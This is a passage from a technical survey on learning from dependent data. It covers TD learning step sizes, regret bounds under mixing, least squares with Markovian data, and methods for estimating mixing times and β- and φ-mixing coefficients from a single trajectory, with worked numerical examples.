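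Lee and Orabona (2026), in *A Single Stepsize Suffices for Unprojected Linear TD(0)*, keep every observation and leave the update as it is. Their step sizes are proportional to 1/(t_mix·√t·log t) and do not involve ω. The proof applies the Poisson equation from the martingale method to the update error with the parameters held fixed, which leaves an extra remainder that is small because the parameters move slowly. By induction, if the parameters have stayed within a certain ball until now, they stay in it at the next step, with high probability for all times at once. Up to logarithms, the error of the averaged parameters is then at most of the order of the smaller of

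t_mix/√T and t_mix²/(ωT).

The fast rate of a data-dropping method by Samsonov and others has only one factor of t_mix, but two of 1/ω. The constants are again impractical. For features of length at most 1, the theorem requires all step sizes to be below 1/(2,304·t_mix), or about 1/15,000 for the two-state chain.

### When the mixing time is unknown

The projected algorithm with α = 1/√T does not use the mixing time t_mix, which appears only in the guarantee. Removing the projection makes the step size depend on t_mix. Lee and Orabona also give a schedule that does not need t_mix, but the constants in its guarantee are doubly exponential in t_mix.

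Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Parameter-Free Temporal Difference Learning*, add a regularisation term to TD and let the step size decay exponentially, by a factor of T over a run of T steps. Their algorithm uses neither t_mix nor ω, needs no projection, and has a guarantee for the last parameter vector instead of an average. They describe the rate as comparable to earlier ones, which is true of its dependence on T. But the leading term is of order

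( ln³T/(ω²T) )·exp( m/ln(1/ρ) ),

where m and ρ are the constants of the mixing bound. With m = 1/2, the exponential factor is 115 at ρ = 0.9 and about 4 × 10²¹ at ρ = 0.99, whereas the mixing time itself grows only tenfold. For slowly mixing chains this guarantee is therefore far worse than one that requires a known mixing time.

Results are better when the learner keeps a separate value for every state. According to Lee and Orabona, Gen Li and co-authors showed in 2020 that the leading error of such a method can match that for independent samples. Mixing adds only a waiting period, and the learner can set the step sizes from the data. The learner could also estimate the mixing time first, but that is a hard problem.

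### From regret to risk

Online learning theory offers another way to analyse step-by-step algorithms, using their regret. An algorithm's regret is the total loss of its successive predictors w(1), …, w(n) minus that of the best fixed predictor. Many algorithms have small regret on every sequence, random or not. For independent data, small regret implies that the average of the predictors has a small expected loss on new data. *The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data* (Agarwal and Duchi, 2012) extends this result to mixing processes.

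When the data come from a trajectory, small regret alone does not guarantee that a fixed predictor will do well in the long run. A counterexample is the two-state chain with values 1 and −1 and loss w·X_t, where w is a number between −1 and 1. Every fixed w has a long-run average loss of zero. An algorithm that always plays w(t) = −X_{t−1} has an average loss of −0.9 per step when λ = 0.9, and its expected regret over 10,000 steps is about −8,650. The algorithm achieves this entirely by predicting the next value from the previous one, so its regret carries no information about the long-run performance of a fixed predictor.

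The extra condition is stability, meaning that successive predictors differ by at most κ(t), which shrinks with t. The proof is the look-back argument in the other direction. The loss of w(t) on the observation k steps later is close to its long-run loss because the chain has forgotten, and close to the loss of the predictor in use at that later time because the algorithm has barely moved. Suppose that losses are convex with slope at most L, and that any two predictors are at most D apart. For every k, the expected excess loss of the averaged predictor is then at most

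E[regret]/n + 2LD·β(k) + (k−1)·(L/n)·(2D + Σκ(t)).

The condition is on β(k), so exponential β-mixing is enough. For gradient methods with κ(t) = D/√t, the last term is about 2LDk/√n. On the two-state chain with λ = 0.9 and LD = 1, dependence adds about 0.49 to the bound after 10,000 observations and 0.09 after a million. The algorithm does not use k, so the guarantee holds for the best k even if the learner does not know the mixing rate, although the learner then cannot compute the guarantee.

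For online kernel regression, Roy and Saminger-Platz show that if φ(t) ≤ Br^t, dependence multiplies the sampling part of their bound on the squared error by 1 + 4Br/(1−r). For the two-state chain, with B = 1/2 and r = 0.9, this factor is 19, the same as the variance factor for the mean. The step sizes do not depend on r, and no projection is necessary because regularisation makes every update contract. The weakness is that the bound on the squared error is proportional to 1/δ, so it becomes large at high confidence. Their later paper, *Online Regularized Learning Algorithms in RKHS with β- and φ-Mixing Sequences* (2025), shows that the error still falls at the rate for independent data when φ(t) decays like t^{−b} with b > 1 rather than exponentially, provided the step sizes shrink more slowly than 1/t.

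### Lower bounds for least squares

Most of these bounds are multiplied by the mixing time, which a better algorithm might avoid. *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2020) resolves this question for linear regression on finite chains. The learner observes X_t, which has d dimensions, and Y_t = w*·X_t + error, and must estimate the best coefficients w*.

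On some chains, every algorithm must wait for a time proportional to the mixing time, even without noise. For example, suppose a chain has two states, and X_t is (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other. Until the chain first switches states, the path contains no information about one of the two coefficients.

If the noise has variance σ² and the errors are independent of the states and of each other, the best achievable excess error is of order σ²d/T once the initial error has died away, as it is for independent data. If the errors may depend on the state, as they do when the true relation is not linear, the excess error for some chains must be at least of order t_mix·σ²d/T. The proof constructs two chains that produce the same data up to time T with high probability but have different best coefficients.

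Stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size, the most common method in practice, reaches neither limit in general. For independent errors, its error is larger by a factor of order t_mix on some chains. For errors that depend on the state, it may never converge to w*. Suppose X = 1 and Y = 1 in one state of the two-state chain, and X = 1/2 and Y = 0 in the other. The best coefficient is 0.8. With a switching probability of 0.05, the algorithm's estimate averages 0.72 in the long run at α = 0.1 and 0.79 at α = 0.01. (With extremely long stays in each state, the estimate would be near 1 half the time and near 0 the other half.) Averaging the estimates over time does not remove this bias, but a smaller step size reduces it.

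Discarding data removes the bias. If the learner uses only one observation in every K, where K is the mixing time multiplied by a constant and log T, successive updates are nearly independent. Bresler and colleagues prove that this simple method is optimal up to logarithmic factors when errors may depend on the state. Their suggested K shows that these factors matter in practice. For the two-state chain with T = 10,000, it is 469, which leaves 21 observations.

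When the errors are independent, the learner can also use the discarded observations. It runs K copies of the algorithm and averages their results. The first copy receives observations 1, K+1, 2K+1 and so on, and the second receives observations 2, K+2, 2K+2 and so on. Each copy receives nearly independent data, and the average has an error of order σ²d/T after a waiting period proportional to the mixing time.

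Experience replay, a common technique in reinforcement learning, can also help by changing the order of the observations. It stores recent observations and draws from them at random. Bresler and colleagues test it on d independent AR(1) coordinates with a = √(1−ε²). Plain gradient descent then needs about d/ε² observations to remove its initial error, because successive states point in almost the same direction and each update mostly repeats the last. Replay from long buffers, with a gap between one buffer and the next, reduces this to about d/ε. The theorem holds only in dimensions of order 10¹⁹ even at ε = 0.21, the largest value it allows, but replay was also much faster in simulations with 10 dimensions and ε = 0.01. Solving the equations exactly would take only d noiseless observations, so gradient descent is slow here because it processes the data in small steps, not because the data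 contain too little information.

### When the learner changes the chain

TD evaluates one fixed policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. In control, the learner also improves the policy as it goes, so the transition kernel changes with θ_t. After conditioning on the state at time t−k, the look-back argument must therefore also compare the actual process with a chain that keeps the policy from time t−k. If moving θ by a distance x changes the kernel by at most Lx in total variation, the distributions of the two processes differ by at most about LGαk²/2 after k steps, so the step size α has to be small compared with 1/k², not just 1/k. The comparison chain must also be close to its own stationary distribution after k steps. Since the policy at time t−k is random, the proof needs constants C and ρ that hold for every policy the algorithm might reach. The usual assumption is therefore uniform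 ergodicity with one pair of constants for all policies.

In some decision problems, the learner's current estimates don't affect how the underlying process moves. One example is optimal stopping, where the learner decides only when to stop, as when exercising a financial option. Bhandari and colleagues extend their bounds to this problem.

A decision process with two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch", violates the assumption. Staying gives a reward of 1 and switching gives 0. The policy switches with probability p = 1/(1 + e^θ), which lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the chain is uniformly ergodic for every θ, with ρ = |1 − 2p|. But no single ρ below 1 works for all θ, and learning drives p toward 0 and ρ toward 1, because switching less often increases the reward. The relaxation time is about 550 steps at θ = 7 and 600,000 at θ = 14. The optimal policy never switches, and its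 chain has no unique stationary distribution.

A common remedy is to force some exploration. If the policy has to choose each action with probability at least 0.01, then ρ = 0.98 works for every policy, and the reward falls by 1 percent. But the rate ρ depends on how easily the chain can move between states. Suppose instead that changing state takes three consecutive "switch" actions and that a single "stay" cancels the attempt. One value of ρ still works for every policy, but the same rule guarantees only about one change of state in a million steps.

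## Estimating the mixing time of a finite chain from one trajectory

Many of the bounds and step sizes so far contain the mixing time or the spectral gap, so a learner needs values for these quantities to compute them. Every irreducible and aperiodic chain on a finite state space is geometrically ergodic, so only the speed of mixing remains to be determined, and a single trajectory may not be enough to determine it.

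Suppose a chain switches between two regimes with probability 0.00001 per step. In the first regime each observation is 1 or 2 with equal probability, independently of the past, and in the second it is 3 or 4. A path of 10,000 steps contains no switch about 90 percent of the time. Such a path has the same distribution as a sequence of fair coin tosses, so no statistical test can detect the other regime from it. Yet the spectral gap is 0.00002, so the relaxation time (its inverse) is 50,000 steps.

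A learner who doesn't know how many states exist therefore cannot get a useful upper limit on the relaxation time. Any procedure whose upper limit is correct with probability 95 percent for every finite chain must return "infinite" at least 95 percent of the time when applied to 10,000 independent coin tosses. If it returned a finite limit more than 5 percent of the time, it would do the same on an otherwise identical chain with a second regime so rare that the path almost never reaches it, and those limits would be too low.

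### Two lower bounds

Things improve somewhat if the learner knows the states. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2019), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, consider a reversible chain on d states that may start anywhere. Let g be its spectral gap and π⋆ its smallest stationary probability. The two numbers together bracket the mixing time:

(1/g − 1)·log 2 ≤ t_mix ≤ (1/g)·log(4/π⋆).

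For the chain with two regimes, this gives a range from 34,700 to 138,600 steps, and the true value is at the lower end.

The first lower bound on the sample size comes from rare states. Consider a two-state chain whose observations are independent and equal to state 2 with probability 0.001. A second chain behaves the same way in state 1 but stays in state 2 with probability 1/2. The gaps are 1 and 0.501. A path of 250 steps from state 1 misses state 2 with probability at least 3/4, and a path that misses state 2 gives no information about which chain produced it. In general, a learner needs on the order of 1/π⋆ observations even to estimate the gap to within 1/8. If the second chain instead left state 2 with probability 0.001, its gap would be only 0.002, and a path that misses state 2 would still not distinguish the chains.

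Common states can cause trouble too. Suppose a chain leaves each of its d states with the same small probability and then jumps to another state at random. Making just one state about half as easy to leave cuts the gap in half. To find out whether there is such a state, the learner has to watch many states for long enough to see how long the chain stays in them. Hsu and colleagues prove that some chains require a path of length proportional to d/g, so a majority of the states may need about 1/g visits each. (The preprint, Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), has an extra factor of log d in this bound, which the published version drops.)

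### Estimating the gap by counting transitions

The obvious estimate of the gap comes from the observed transition frequencies. Let N_i be the number of visits to state i and N_ij the number of transitions from i to j. The estimator forms the matrix with entries

N_ij / √(N_i·N_j),

averages it with its transpose, and takes 1 minus the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues other than the top one.

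The scaling by square roots turns the transition matrix of a reversible chain into a symmetric matrix with the same eigenvalues. Perturbing a symmetric matrix moves each eigenvalue by at most the size of the perturbation. Hsu and colleagues bound that perturbation by cutting the path into blocks and applying an inequality for sums of independent random matrices. Up to logarithmic factors, the error in the estimated gap is at most of order 1/√(π⋆·g·n).

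This is an absolute error, but an estimate of a small gap is useful only if its relative error is small. To estimate g to within a fraction ε, the bound requires on the order of 1/(π⋆g³ε²) observations. For the chain with two regimes, 1/(π⋆g³) is 5 × 10¹⁴.

Skipping steps greatly reduces the relative error in the estimate of g. If the learner keeps only every a-th observation, the gap changes from g to 1 − (1−g)^a. The number of observations falls by a factor of a, but for a up to about 1/g the gap grows by nearly the same factor, so the absolute error stays about the same. When the new gap is a sizeable fraction of 1, a small absolute error is also a small relative error, and the learner can solve for g. For example, if g = 0.1 and a = 4, the new gap is 0.344. Overestimating it by 0.03 gives an estimate of 0.11 for g, which is 10 percent too high, while the same absolute error in estimating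 g directly would be 30 percent.

Since g is unknown, the algorithm doubles a until the estimated gap exceeds 0.31. It then requires on the order of 1/(π⋆gε²) observations, up to logarithmic factors. This is 200,000/ε² for the chain with two regimes. When all states are equally likely, it matches the lower bound of d/g for a fixed ε.

### An interval that needs no prior knowledge

A learner cannot determine from these results whether its own path is long enough, because the error bound contains the unknown g and π⋆. If the estimated gap is 0.99, the true gap may be close to 0.99, or it may be so close to zero that the estimate is uninformative.

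Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by using the fact that each time the chain visits state i, it draws the next state afresh from the same distribution. The accuracy of the estimated transition probabilities out of i therefore depends only on the number of visits to i, which the learner can see, and not on how fast the chain mixes.

1. Estimate the transition matrix from the counts, with an error limit for every entry that depends on the number of visits.
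2. Compute the stationary distribution of the estimated matrix. The visit frequencies would be simpler to use, but their accuracy depends on the unknown mixing time.
3. Calculate from the estimated matrix how sensitive its stationary distribution is to errors in the entries.
4. Combine these limits into an interval for the gap, using the symmetric matrix as before.

The resulting interval contains the true gap with the chosen probability for every reversible chain on d states and every n. The interval also gives a stopping rule. The learner recomputes it whenever the sample size doubles, using a smaller failure probability each time so that the total stays below δ, and stops once the interval is narrow enough relative to its lower end.

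The lower bounds still hold, because they concern accuracy, while the interval is guaranteed only to cover the true value. Its width depends on the path. If a path of the two-regime chain never switches regimes, it never visits states 3 and 4, so the error limits for those states are infinite and the interval includes every possible gap. But the algorithm takes the number of states, d, as an input. If d is wrongly set to 2, the same 10,000 observations give an upper limit of about 1.2 on the relaxation time, when the true value is 50,000.

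A hidden regime has the same effect even if the learner has seen every possible observation. Suppose both regimes produce 1s and 2s, and the probability of a 1 is 0.4 in one regime and 0.6 in the other. The sequence of 1s and 2s is then not a Markov chain, so the guarantee does not apply. A path that never switches regimes would again give an upper limit of about 1.2.

The interval is also wide where it does apply. The upper limit on the relaxation time is finite only once the width is smaller than the gap, which takes on the order of 1/(π⋆³g⁴) observations. For the symmetric two-state chain with switching probability 0.05, whose relaxation time is 10, a finite upper limit at 95 percent confidence takes about 76,000 observations, and confining the relaxation time to between 6.7 and 20 takes about 230,000. Estimating the two switching probabilities directly gives the gap to within about 9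 percent from 10,000 observations. For the chain with two regimes, the upper limit becomes finite only after roughly 10²⁰ steps, although 10 million steps contain about 100 switches. Hsu and colleagues also describe a narrower interval, obtained by inserting the lower limits for g and π⋆ into the earlier error bound. It eventually shrinks at the better rate, but it can be used only once the first interval excludes zero.

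### Chains that are not reversible

Without reversibility, the scaled matrix is no longer symmetric, and its eigenvalues can be far more sensitive to errors. For a chain with d states, the general perturbation bound gives an interval whose width shrinks like n^{−1/(2d)}, so with 10 states, halving the width would take about a million times as much data.

Exact eigenvalues would not solve the problem either, since their link to the mixing time is much looser for non-reversible chains. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains*, therefore estimate Paulin's pseudo-spectral gap γ_ps, the fraction of variance that k steps are sure to remove, divided by k, for the best k. It brackets the mixing time much as the ordinary gap does for reversible chains:

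1/(2γ_ps) ≤ t_mix ≤ (1/γ_ps)·log(4e/π⋆).

Their three-state example shows why one has to look more than one step ahead. The chain always goes from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, and from 3 it returns to 1 or stays at 3 with equal probability. One step may leave a function's variance unchanged. For example, it turns the indicator of state 2 into the indicator of state 1, which has the same variance because the two states have the same stationary probability. Two steps remove at least 59 percent of the variance of every function, so γ_ps is 0.295. The resulting bounds on the mixing time are 1.7 and 12.8, and the actual mixing time is 3.

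The estimator computes the removed fraction for each k from observations k steps apart. The fraction cannot exceed 1, so each k contributes at most 1/k to the maximum, and the learner can leave out large values of k with a known bound on the error. In the 2019 analysis, the estimator needs on the order of 1/(π⋆γ_ps³ε²) observations, similar to the first estimator for reversible chains.

Skipping steps helps here as well, but less. For a reversible chain, the gap of the skipped chain determines the original gap exactly. For other chains, the two gaps are related only by inequalities, so a precise estimate of one does not give a precise estimate of the other. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2022), in *Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible Markov Chains*, show that about 1/(π⋆γ_ps) observations, up to logarithms, are enough to find γ_ps to within a factor of 6. Their bound for higher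 accuracy still contains the cube. They also construct an interval from the data alone, using a number of values of k that depends on how often the path has visited the rarest state. With two equally common states and 10,000 observations, they examine values only up to k = 2.

Both kinds of gap leave a factor of log(1/π⋆) between the lower and upper limits on the mixing time. Wolfer (2024), in *Empirical and instance‐dependent estimation of Markov chain and mixing time*, removes this factor by working directly with total variation distance. The Wolfer approach uses a quantity c, the largest value of (1 − d(s))/s over all s, where d(s) is the largest distance between the s-step distributions from any two starting states. In effect, c is the fastest guaranteed rate at which the distributions of two copies of the chain come to overlap when the copies start from the worst pair of states.

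The mixing time then lies between 0.5/c and 2.4/c for every finite chain. The lower bound holds because after t_mix steps any two starting states give distributions at most 1/2 apart, so c is at least 1/(2t_mix). The upper bound holds because the largest distance after several rounds of s steps is at most the product of the largest distances for each round. In the three-state example c is 1/6, so the mixing time is between 3 and 14.

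The learner must now estimate every row of the transition matrix accurately in total variation. The leading error for row i is the sum of the square roots of its transition probabilities, divided by √N_i. This sum is 2 for a state with 4 equally likely successors and 10 for a state with 100, so sparse chains require much less data. In the worst case, the learner needs on the order of d·t_mix/π⋆ observations, d times as many as it needs to estimate γ_ps to within a constant factor.

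### Averaging over the starting state

All of these sample sizes contain 1/π⋆, since the mixing time is a worst case over starting states and the worst one may be a state that the chain hardly ever visits. Wolfer and Alquier replace the worst case with the average under π. Their average-mixing time t♯(ξ) is the first t at which

Σ_x π(x)·‖P^t(x,·) − π‖ ≤ ξ.

The left-hand side is the β-mixing coefficient β(t) of the stationary chain.

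The average-mixing time can be far shorter than the mixing time. The earlier two-state chain enters state 1 with probability 0.000001 and leaves it with probability 0.000099. Its mixing time is about 13,800 steps, because the effect of starting in state 1 lasts that long, but β(1) is below 0.02, so t♯(1/4) is 1. The ratio of the mixing time to the average-mixing time can be arbitrarily large, even with two states. The average-mixing time can also be finite when the mixing time is infinite, as for the AR(1) process with a = 0.9, where the earlier bound on β gives t♯(0.05) ≤ 28.

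Averaging makes no difference when the distance to π is the same from every starting state. This is true at every step for the four states of the chain with two regimes, so t♯(1/4) equals the mixing time, 34,700.

To estimate t♯(ξ), Wolfer and Alquier estimate β(s) for s = 1, 2, 3, … from counts of pairs s steps apart and take the first s at which the estimate is at most ξ. If β falls very slowly near the level ξ, a tiny error in its estimate can change this s greatly, so they guarantee only that the result lies between t♯(ξ(1+ε)) and t♯(ξ(1−ε)). For a stationary path on d states, the required number of observations is of order d²·t_mix/(ξ²ε²), up to logarithms. This number has no factor of 1/π⋆, because a state that the path has missed is probably rare and can then contribute little to the average, but it still includes the worst-case mixing time t_mix. For infinitely many states, Wolfer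 and Alquier require the square roots of the probabilities of successive pairs to have a finite sum.

The constants are large. For the symmetric two-state chain with switching probability 0.05, the theorem requires about 630 million observations to place the average-mixing time between 5 and 9 steps with 95 percent confidence, using ξ = 1/4 and ε = 0.2.

The method also gives no warning when the path is too short. If a path of the two-regime chain never switches regimes, the estimate of t♯(1/4) is 1. Wolfer and Alquier give a confidence interval, but it is valid only once n exceeds a threshold that depends on the unknown mixing time. The interval of Hsu and colleagues, given the correct number of states, would at least be infinite here.

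A learner can use the average-mixing time in any bound that depends on β, including the bounds from the blocking method, Mohri and Rostamizadeh's Rademacher bound, and Agarwal and Duchi's regret bound. The spectral inequalities and Paulin's version of McDiarmid's inequality depend instead on the gap or the worst-case mixing time.

The level ξ has to be small in such a bound, because the coupling must succeed for all the blocks at once. Wolfer and Alquier show that, under exponential mixing, the average of a function between −1 and 1 exceeds its mean by at most ε with probability 1 − δ once n is of order

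t♯(ξ)·log(1/δ)/ε², with ξ = δε²/(64·log(4/δ)).

Here t♯ has to come from an exponential upper bound on β, not from β itself. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ξ is about 0.0000018. In the chain that spends 1 percent of its time in state 1, the average-mixing time at level ξ is 93,000 steps, while a bound based on the mixing time would use 13,800. Averaging therefore makes the guarantee worse for this chain, but it helps if the slow states have a total probability below ξ. If the chain entered state 1 with probability 10⁻¹¹, it would spend a ten-millionth of its time there. The average-mixing time at level ξ would then be 1, and the mixing time would still be about 14,000.

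Estimating t♯ at such a small level is hardly feasible, since the required sample size grows like 1/ξ². An estimate at ξ = 1/4 needs a smaller sample, but it does not show how β behaves at larger lags, so the learner has to assume an exponential rate to extrapolate to the smaller level.

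## Estimating mixing coefficients on continuous state spaces

The methods in the previous section count transitions between states. This works on a finite state space because a long enough path visits every state many times, and every irreducible and aperiodic chain is geometrically ergodic. On the real line, an AR(1) path never returns to exactly the same value, and an irreducible and aperiodic chain may not be geometrically ergodic.

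Geometric ergodicity can fail because of states that an observed path will almost certainly never reach. Take the AR(1) process with a = 0.5 and change it only beyond 20 stationary standard deviations, so that the expected next state there is only 2τ²/|x| closer to zero than the present state x. This pull towards zero is so weak that return times no longer have an exponential tail, and the modified process is not geometrically ergodic. But a path of a million steps from zero gets that far with probability below 10⁻⁸⁰, and otherwise it is identical to a path of the original process, so no test on such a path can reliably tell the two processes apart. The change also has almost no effect on β(m) at the lags a learner would use, because β(m) averages over the stationary distribution. Estimating β(m) at particular lags is therefore a more realistic aim than testing for geometric ergodicity.

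Even a single mixing coefficient cannot be estimated reliably unless the transition densities are smooth. Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into a billion equal cells, and each cell is assigned a random half of all the cells as its permitted successors. From any state, the chain jumps to a uniformly distributed point in the permitted cells. Then β(1) is about 1/2. But until the path returns to a cell it has already visited, it is indistinguishable from a sequence of independent uniform draws, for which β(1) = 0. The probability of such a return within 10,000 steps is only about 5 percent, so an estimator that is accurate for independent draws will be wrong for most of these chains.

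### Consistency without a rate

Some estimators converge to the true value for stationary ergodic processes in general, Markov or not. Nobel (2006) used hypothesis tests to estimate polynomial decay rates for covariance-based mixing conditions. In *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*, Khaleghi and Lugosi (2021) estimate the sum β(1) + β(2) + … from one path of any stationary ergodic process. The estimate diverges if the sum is infinite. When the sum is finite, they can also estimate each β(m) separately.

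The estimator divides the range of the data into 2^ℓ intervals and records only which interval contains each observation. Blocks of a fixed length then have finitely many possible patterns, and by the ergodic theorem the frequency of each pattern converges to its probability. These frequencies are used to estimate a coarse version of β(m), which never exceeds β(m) and approaches it as the intervals shrink and the blocks lengthen.

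The ergodic theorem does not determine how fast Khaleghi and Lugosi can refine the intervals. If the coefficients have a finite sum, the variance of a frequency over t blocks is at most 4/t times that sum, so Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of a large error. Since the sum is fixed but unknown, they let the sample size grow fast enough between refinements that the error probabilities have a finite total whatever the sum is. Then, with probability 1, only finitely many large errors occur.

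The number of blocks required grows very quickly with the number of intervals. For blocks of two successive observations, a tolerance of 0.1 and an error probability of 0.05 times the unknown sum, the schedule requires about 5.5 × 10¹⁴ blocks with two intervals and about 10¹⁶⁰ with four.

The estimators can also be used to test hypotheses, such as β(m) ≤ 0.9^m at every lag m. If the coefficients have a finite sum, then with probability 1 the test is correct at every sample size beyond some point. That point depends on the process and the path, and the learner cannot tell whether the sample size has passed it. A test altered to return "yes" at every sample size below a trillion would be just as consistent, so consistency guarantees nothing about the answer from 10,000 observations.

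Grunewalder and Khaleghi point out that no rate exists for stationary ergodic processes in general, which include chains that switch arbitrarily rarely, so a better analysis could not supply the missing rate. If a user could bound the sum of the coefficients in advance, Khaleghi and Lugosi's inequality would give a finite-sample guarantee, but only for the coarse version of β(m), which may be far smaller than β(m).

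The φ-mixing coefficients are harder to estimate because they condition on past events no matter how rare, and Khaleghi and Lugosi left open whether their sum could be estimated. *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients* (Yao, 2026) shows that it can be for every stationary ergodic process. The estimator ignores conditioning events whose observed frequency is below a cutoff, and the cutoff falls as the path grows, so every event of positive probability is eventually included. As with β-mixing, the individual coefficients can also be estimated if the sum is finite.

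This theorem gives no rate either, and Yao does not claim computational efficiency. For the AR(1) process with a = 0.5, φ(m) = 1 at every lag, so the correct answer is infinity. Yao's schedule keeps the estimate at 0 until n reaches 989,184. The estimate then becomes about 0.17, the amount by which a positive value raises the probability that the next value is positive, and stays there until n passes 10¹²³⁹.

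### Density estimates for pairs of states

Grunewalder and Khaleghi obtain a rate by restricting the class of processes. They assume a stationary, geometrically ergodic Markov chain with real values. For such a chain, β(m) depends only on the pair (X_0, X_m). If f_m is the joint density of the pair and f_0 the density of a single state, then

β(m) = ½ ∫∫ |f_m(x, y) − f_0(x)·f_0(y)| dx dy.

The estimator puts density estimates into this formula.

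1. Choose a gap k of at least m, and keep the pairs (X_t, X_{t+m}) for t = 0, 2(k+1), 4(k+1) and so on. This leaves about n/(2k) pairs.
2. Estimate f_m with a kernel density estimator, which places a small bump of width h at each pair and averages the bumps.
3. Integrate over one coordinate to get an estimate of f_0.
4. Compute the integral above from the two estimates.

The smoothness condition excludes chains like the one with a billion cells. It requires f_m to lie in a Besov space of order s > 1 with norm at most Λ. Roughly, f_m must have [s] derivatives whose absolute values have finite integrals, where [s] is the largest whole number below s. The pair must also have some finite moments. The learner must know s and Λ, because the theorem's choices of kernel and bandwidth h depend on them.

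The AR(1) process with normal noise satisfies the condition for every s, but Λ can be large. At a = 0.99, the joint density of two successive states is a narrow ridge whose width across the diagonal is about 14 percent of the stationary standard deviation. A kernel wider than the ridge blurs it and makes the dependence look weaker than it is. Slow mixing therefore makes estimation harder even before the learner discards any data.

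The proof uses Berbee's coupling to replace the N kept pairs with independent copies. The expected error is then at most

C·N^{−[s]/(2[s]+2)} + 2N·β(k).

The first term is the error of density estimation from independent pairs, and the second comes from the coupling. Now suppose that the learner has numbers η and γ with β(k) ≤ ηe^{−γk} for every k. A gap of order (log n)/γ makes the second term small, and the expected error is of order

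(log n / γ)·n^{−[s]/(2[s]+2)}

for every lag m up to the gap. With [s] = 1 the power is n^{−1/4}, so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data. With [s] = 2 it takes about 8 times as much, and for very smooth densities the factor approaches 4.

On a finite state space, observed frequencies replace the density estimates, and the smoothness condition is unnecessary. The error is then of order (log n)/√n, multiplied by the number of states and by 1/γ. Another version of the theorem covers all lags up to about (log n)/γ at once. The constants are large here too. For the symmetric two-state chain with λ = 0.9, even if the learner supplies the exact values η = 1/2 and γ = 0.105, the bound on the expected error exceeds 1 until about 1.1 million observations and falls to 0.05 at about a billion.

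### A disputed rate

McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms*, gave an earlier estimator of β(m) based on counts in histogram bins. They complain that the mixing assumptions in learning theory for time series "are never tested". For processes that are not Markov, they compare blocks of d observations and let d grow slowly with n. They give a consistency theorem for β-mixing processes with smooth densities. For Markov processes in which the next state depends on at most the last d states, they also state an error of nearly 1/√n, whatever the dimension.

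Grunewalder and Khaleghi could not verify this rate and consider it highly unlikely to be right because it does not depend on the dimension. Under such weak smoothness, the error in estimating a density in D dimensions is about n^{−1/(2+D)} even from independent data. Khaleghi and Lugosi had also reported that they could not verify some of the main claims.

The proof confirms the doubt. McDonald and colleagues show in a lemma that the expected error of the histogram for pairs of real-valued states is of order 1/(h√n) + h, where h is the bin width. With the best choice of h, this is of order n^{−1/4}. Their concentration inequality controls only how far the error fluctuates above its expected value, but the proof of the fast rate then leaves out the expected value.

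The bin width in the theorem is also too small. For pairs from a first-order chain, it is about n^{−4/5} up to logarithmic factors, which gives about n^{1.6} bins for n pairs. Nearly all the bins are empty, so the estimate tends to 1 even when the data are independent. A width of n^{−1/4} would fix this and give an error of order n^{−1/4} up to logarithmic factors, the same power that Grunewalder and Khaleghi obtain for [s] = 1. McDonald and colleagues do not seem to have published a correction or a reply.

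Their practical method for choosing the bin width does not depend on the disputed rate. They build many artificial series from blocks of the data, at each step repeating the previous block with probability 1/2 and otherwise drawing a new one at random. The true coefficient of such a series at a lag of one block is close to 1/2, and they choose the bin width for which the estimates vary least across the series.

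### The bound that the learner must supply

The gap k in Grunewalder and Khaleghi's method depends on η and γ, which describe the decay that the learner wants to measure. In an earlier version of the paper, they say explicitly that the learner doesn't know the true constants but has a lower bound on the rate and an upper bound on the factor in front of the exponential. The method therefore requires geometric ergodicity and a valid exponential bound, and it gives more accurate values of β(m) at particular lags.

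Other finite-sample results are also circular because they depend on the coefficients being estimated. The deviation bound in *Estimating β-mixing coefficients* (2011), the conference version of the histogram paper, contains a term proportional to β, and Khaleghi and Lugosi's inequality contains the sum of the coefficients.

A cautious bound is safe but wastes data. For AR(1), Grunewalder and Khaleghi let the learner supply an upper limit b on |a| instead of η and γ. This gives β(m) of at most about 0.4·b^m, and they set the gap to

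k = [ log log(1/b) + (3/2)·log n ] / log(1/b), rounded down.

The table shows how many pairs this leaves from 5 million observations.

| Assumed upper limit b | Gap k | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 75,757 |
| 0.9 | 198 | 12,562 |
| 0.99 | 1,844 | 1,354 |
| 0.999 | 16,222 | 153 |

If the assumed bound ηe^{−γm} on β(m) is too low, the pairs are more dependent than the proof allows, and the error guarantee no longer holds. An estimate of β(m) that exceeds the bound by more than the guaranteed error is evidence that the bound or the smoothness condition is false. But an estimate below the bound does not confirm the bound, because a path that has stayed in one regime of a slowly switching process would also give a low estimate.

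The estimates are also too imprecise to use directly in the blocking argument, which needed β(k) below 0.00007 for 10,000 observations at a = 0.5. The required level falls almost like 1/n, while the guaranteed estimation error is at best of order (log n)/√n. Sampling noise biases estimates of small coefficients upwards because the formula integrates absolute differences, so even independent data give a positive estimate. The learner can measure β only at short lags, where it is large, and has to extrapolate to longer lags using the assumed exponential decay.

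### Simulations and the autocorrelation shortcut

Grunewalder and Khaleghi test their estimator on an AR(1) process with a = 0.5, for which β(1), β(3) and β(5) are about 0.185, 0.040 and 0.010. They set b = 0.9 and average over 20 runs. The estimates approach the true values on paths of up to 5 million observations.

A method that uses knowledge of the model does much better. In a Gaussian AR(1) process, the correlation between two states m steps apart determines their joint distribution and hence β(m), so one can estimate β(m) from the sample autocorrelation at lag m. In the simulations, this method converged on paths of at most 200,000 observations.

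The shortcut fails when the normal model is wrong. Grunewalder and Khaleghi replace each X_t by exp(X_t) minus its mean, a one-to-one transformation that leaves every β(m) unchanged but changes the autocorrelations. At lag 1 the autocorrelation falls from 0.5 to 0.34, and the shortcut converges to about 0.116 instead of 0.185. At lags 3 and 5 its limits are about half the true values, so a learner who relied on them would underestimate the dependence in the data. On paths of up to 10 million observations, the density estimator still approaches the true values.

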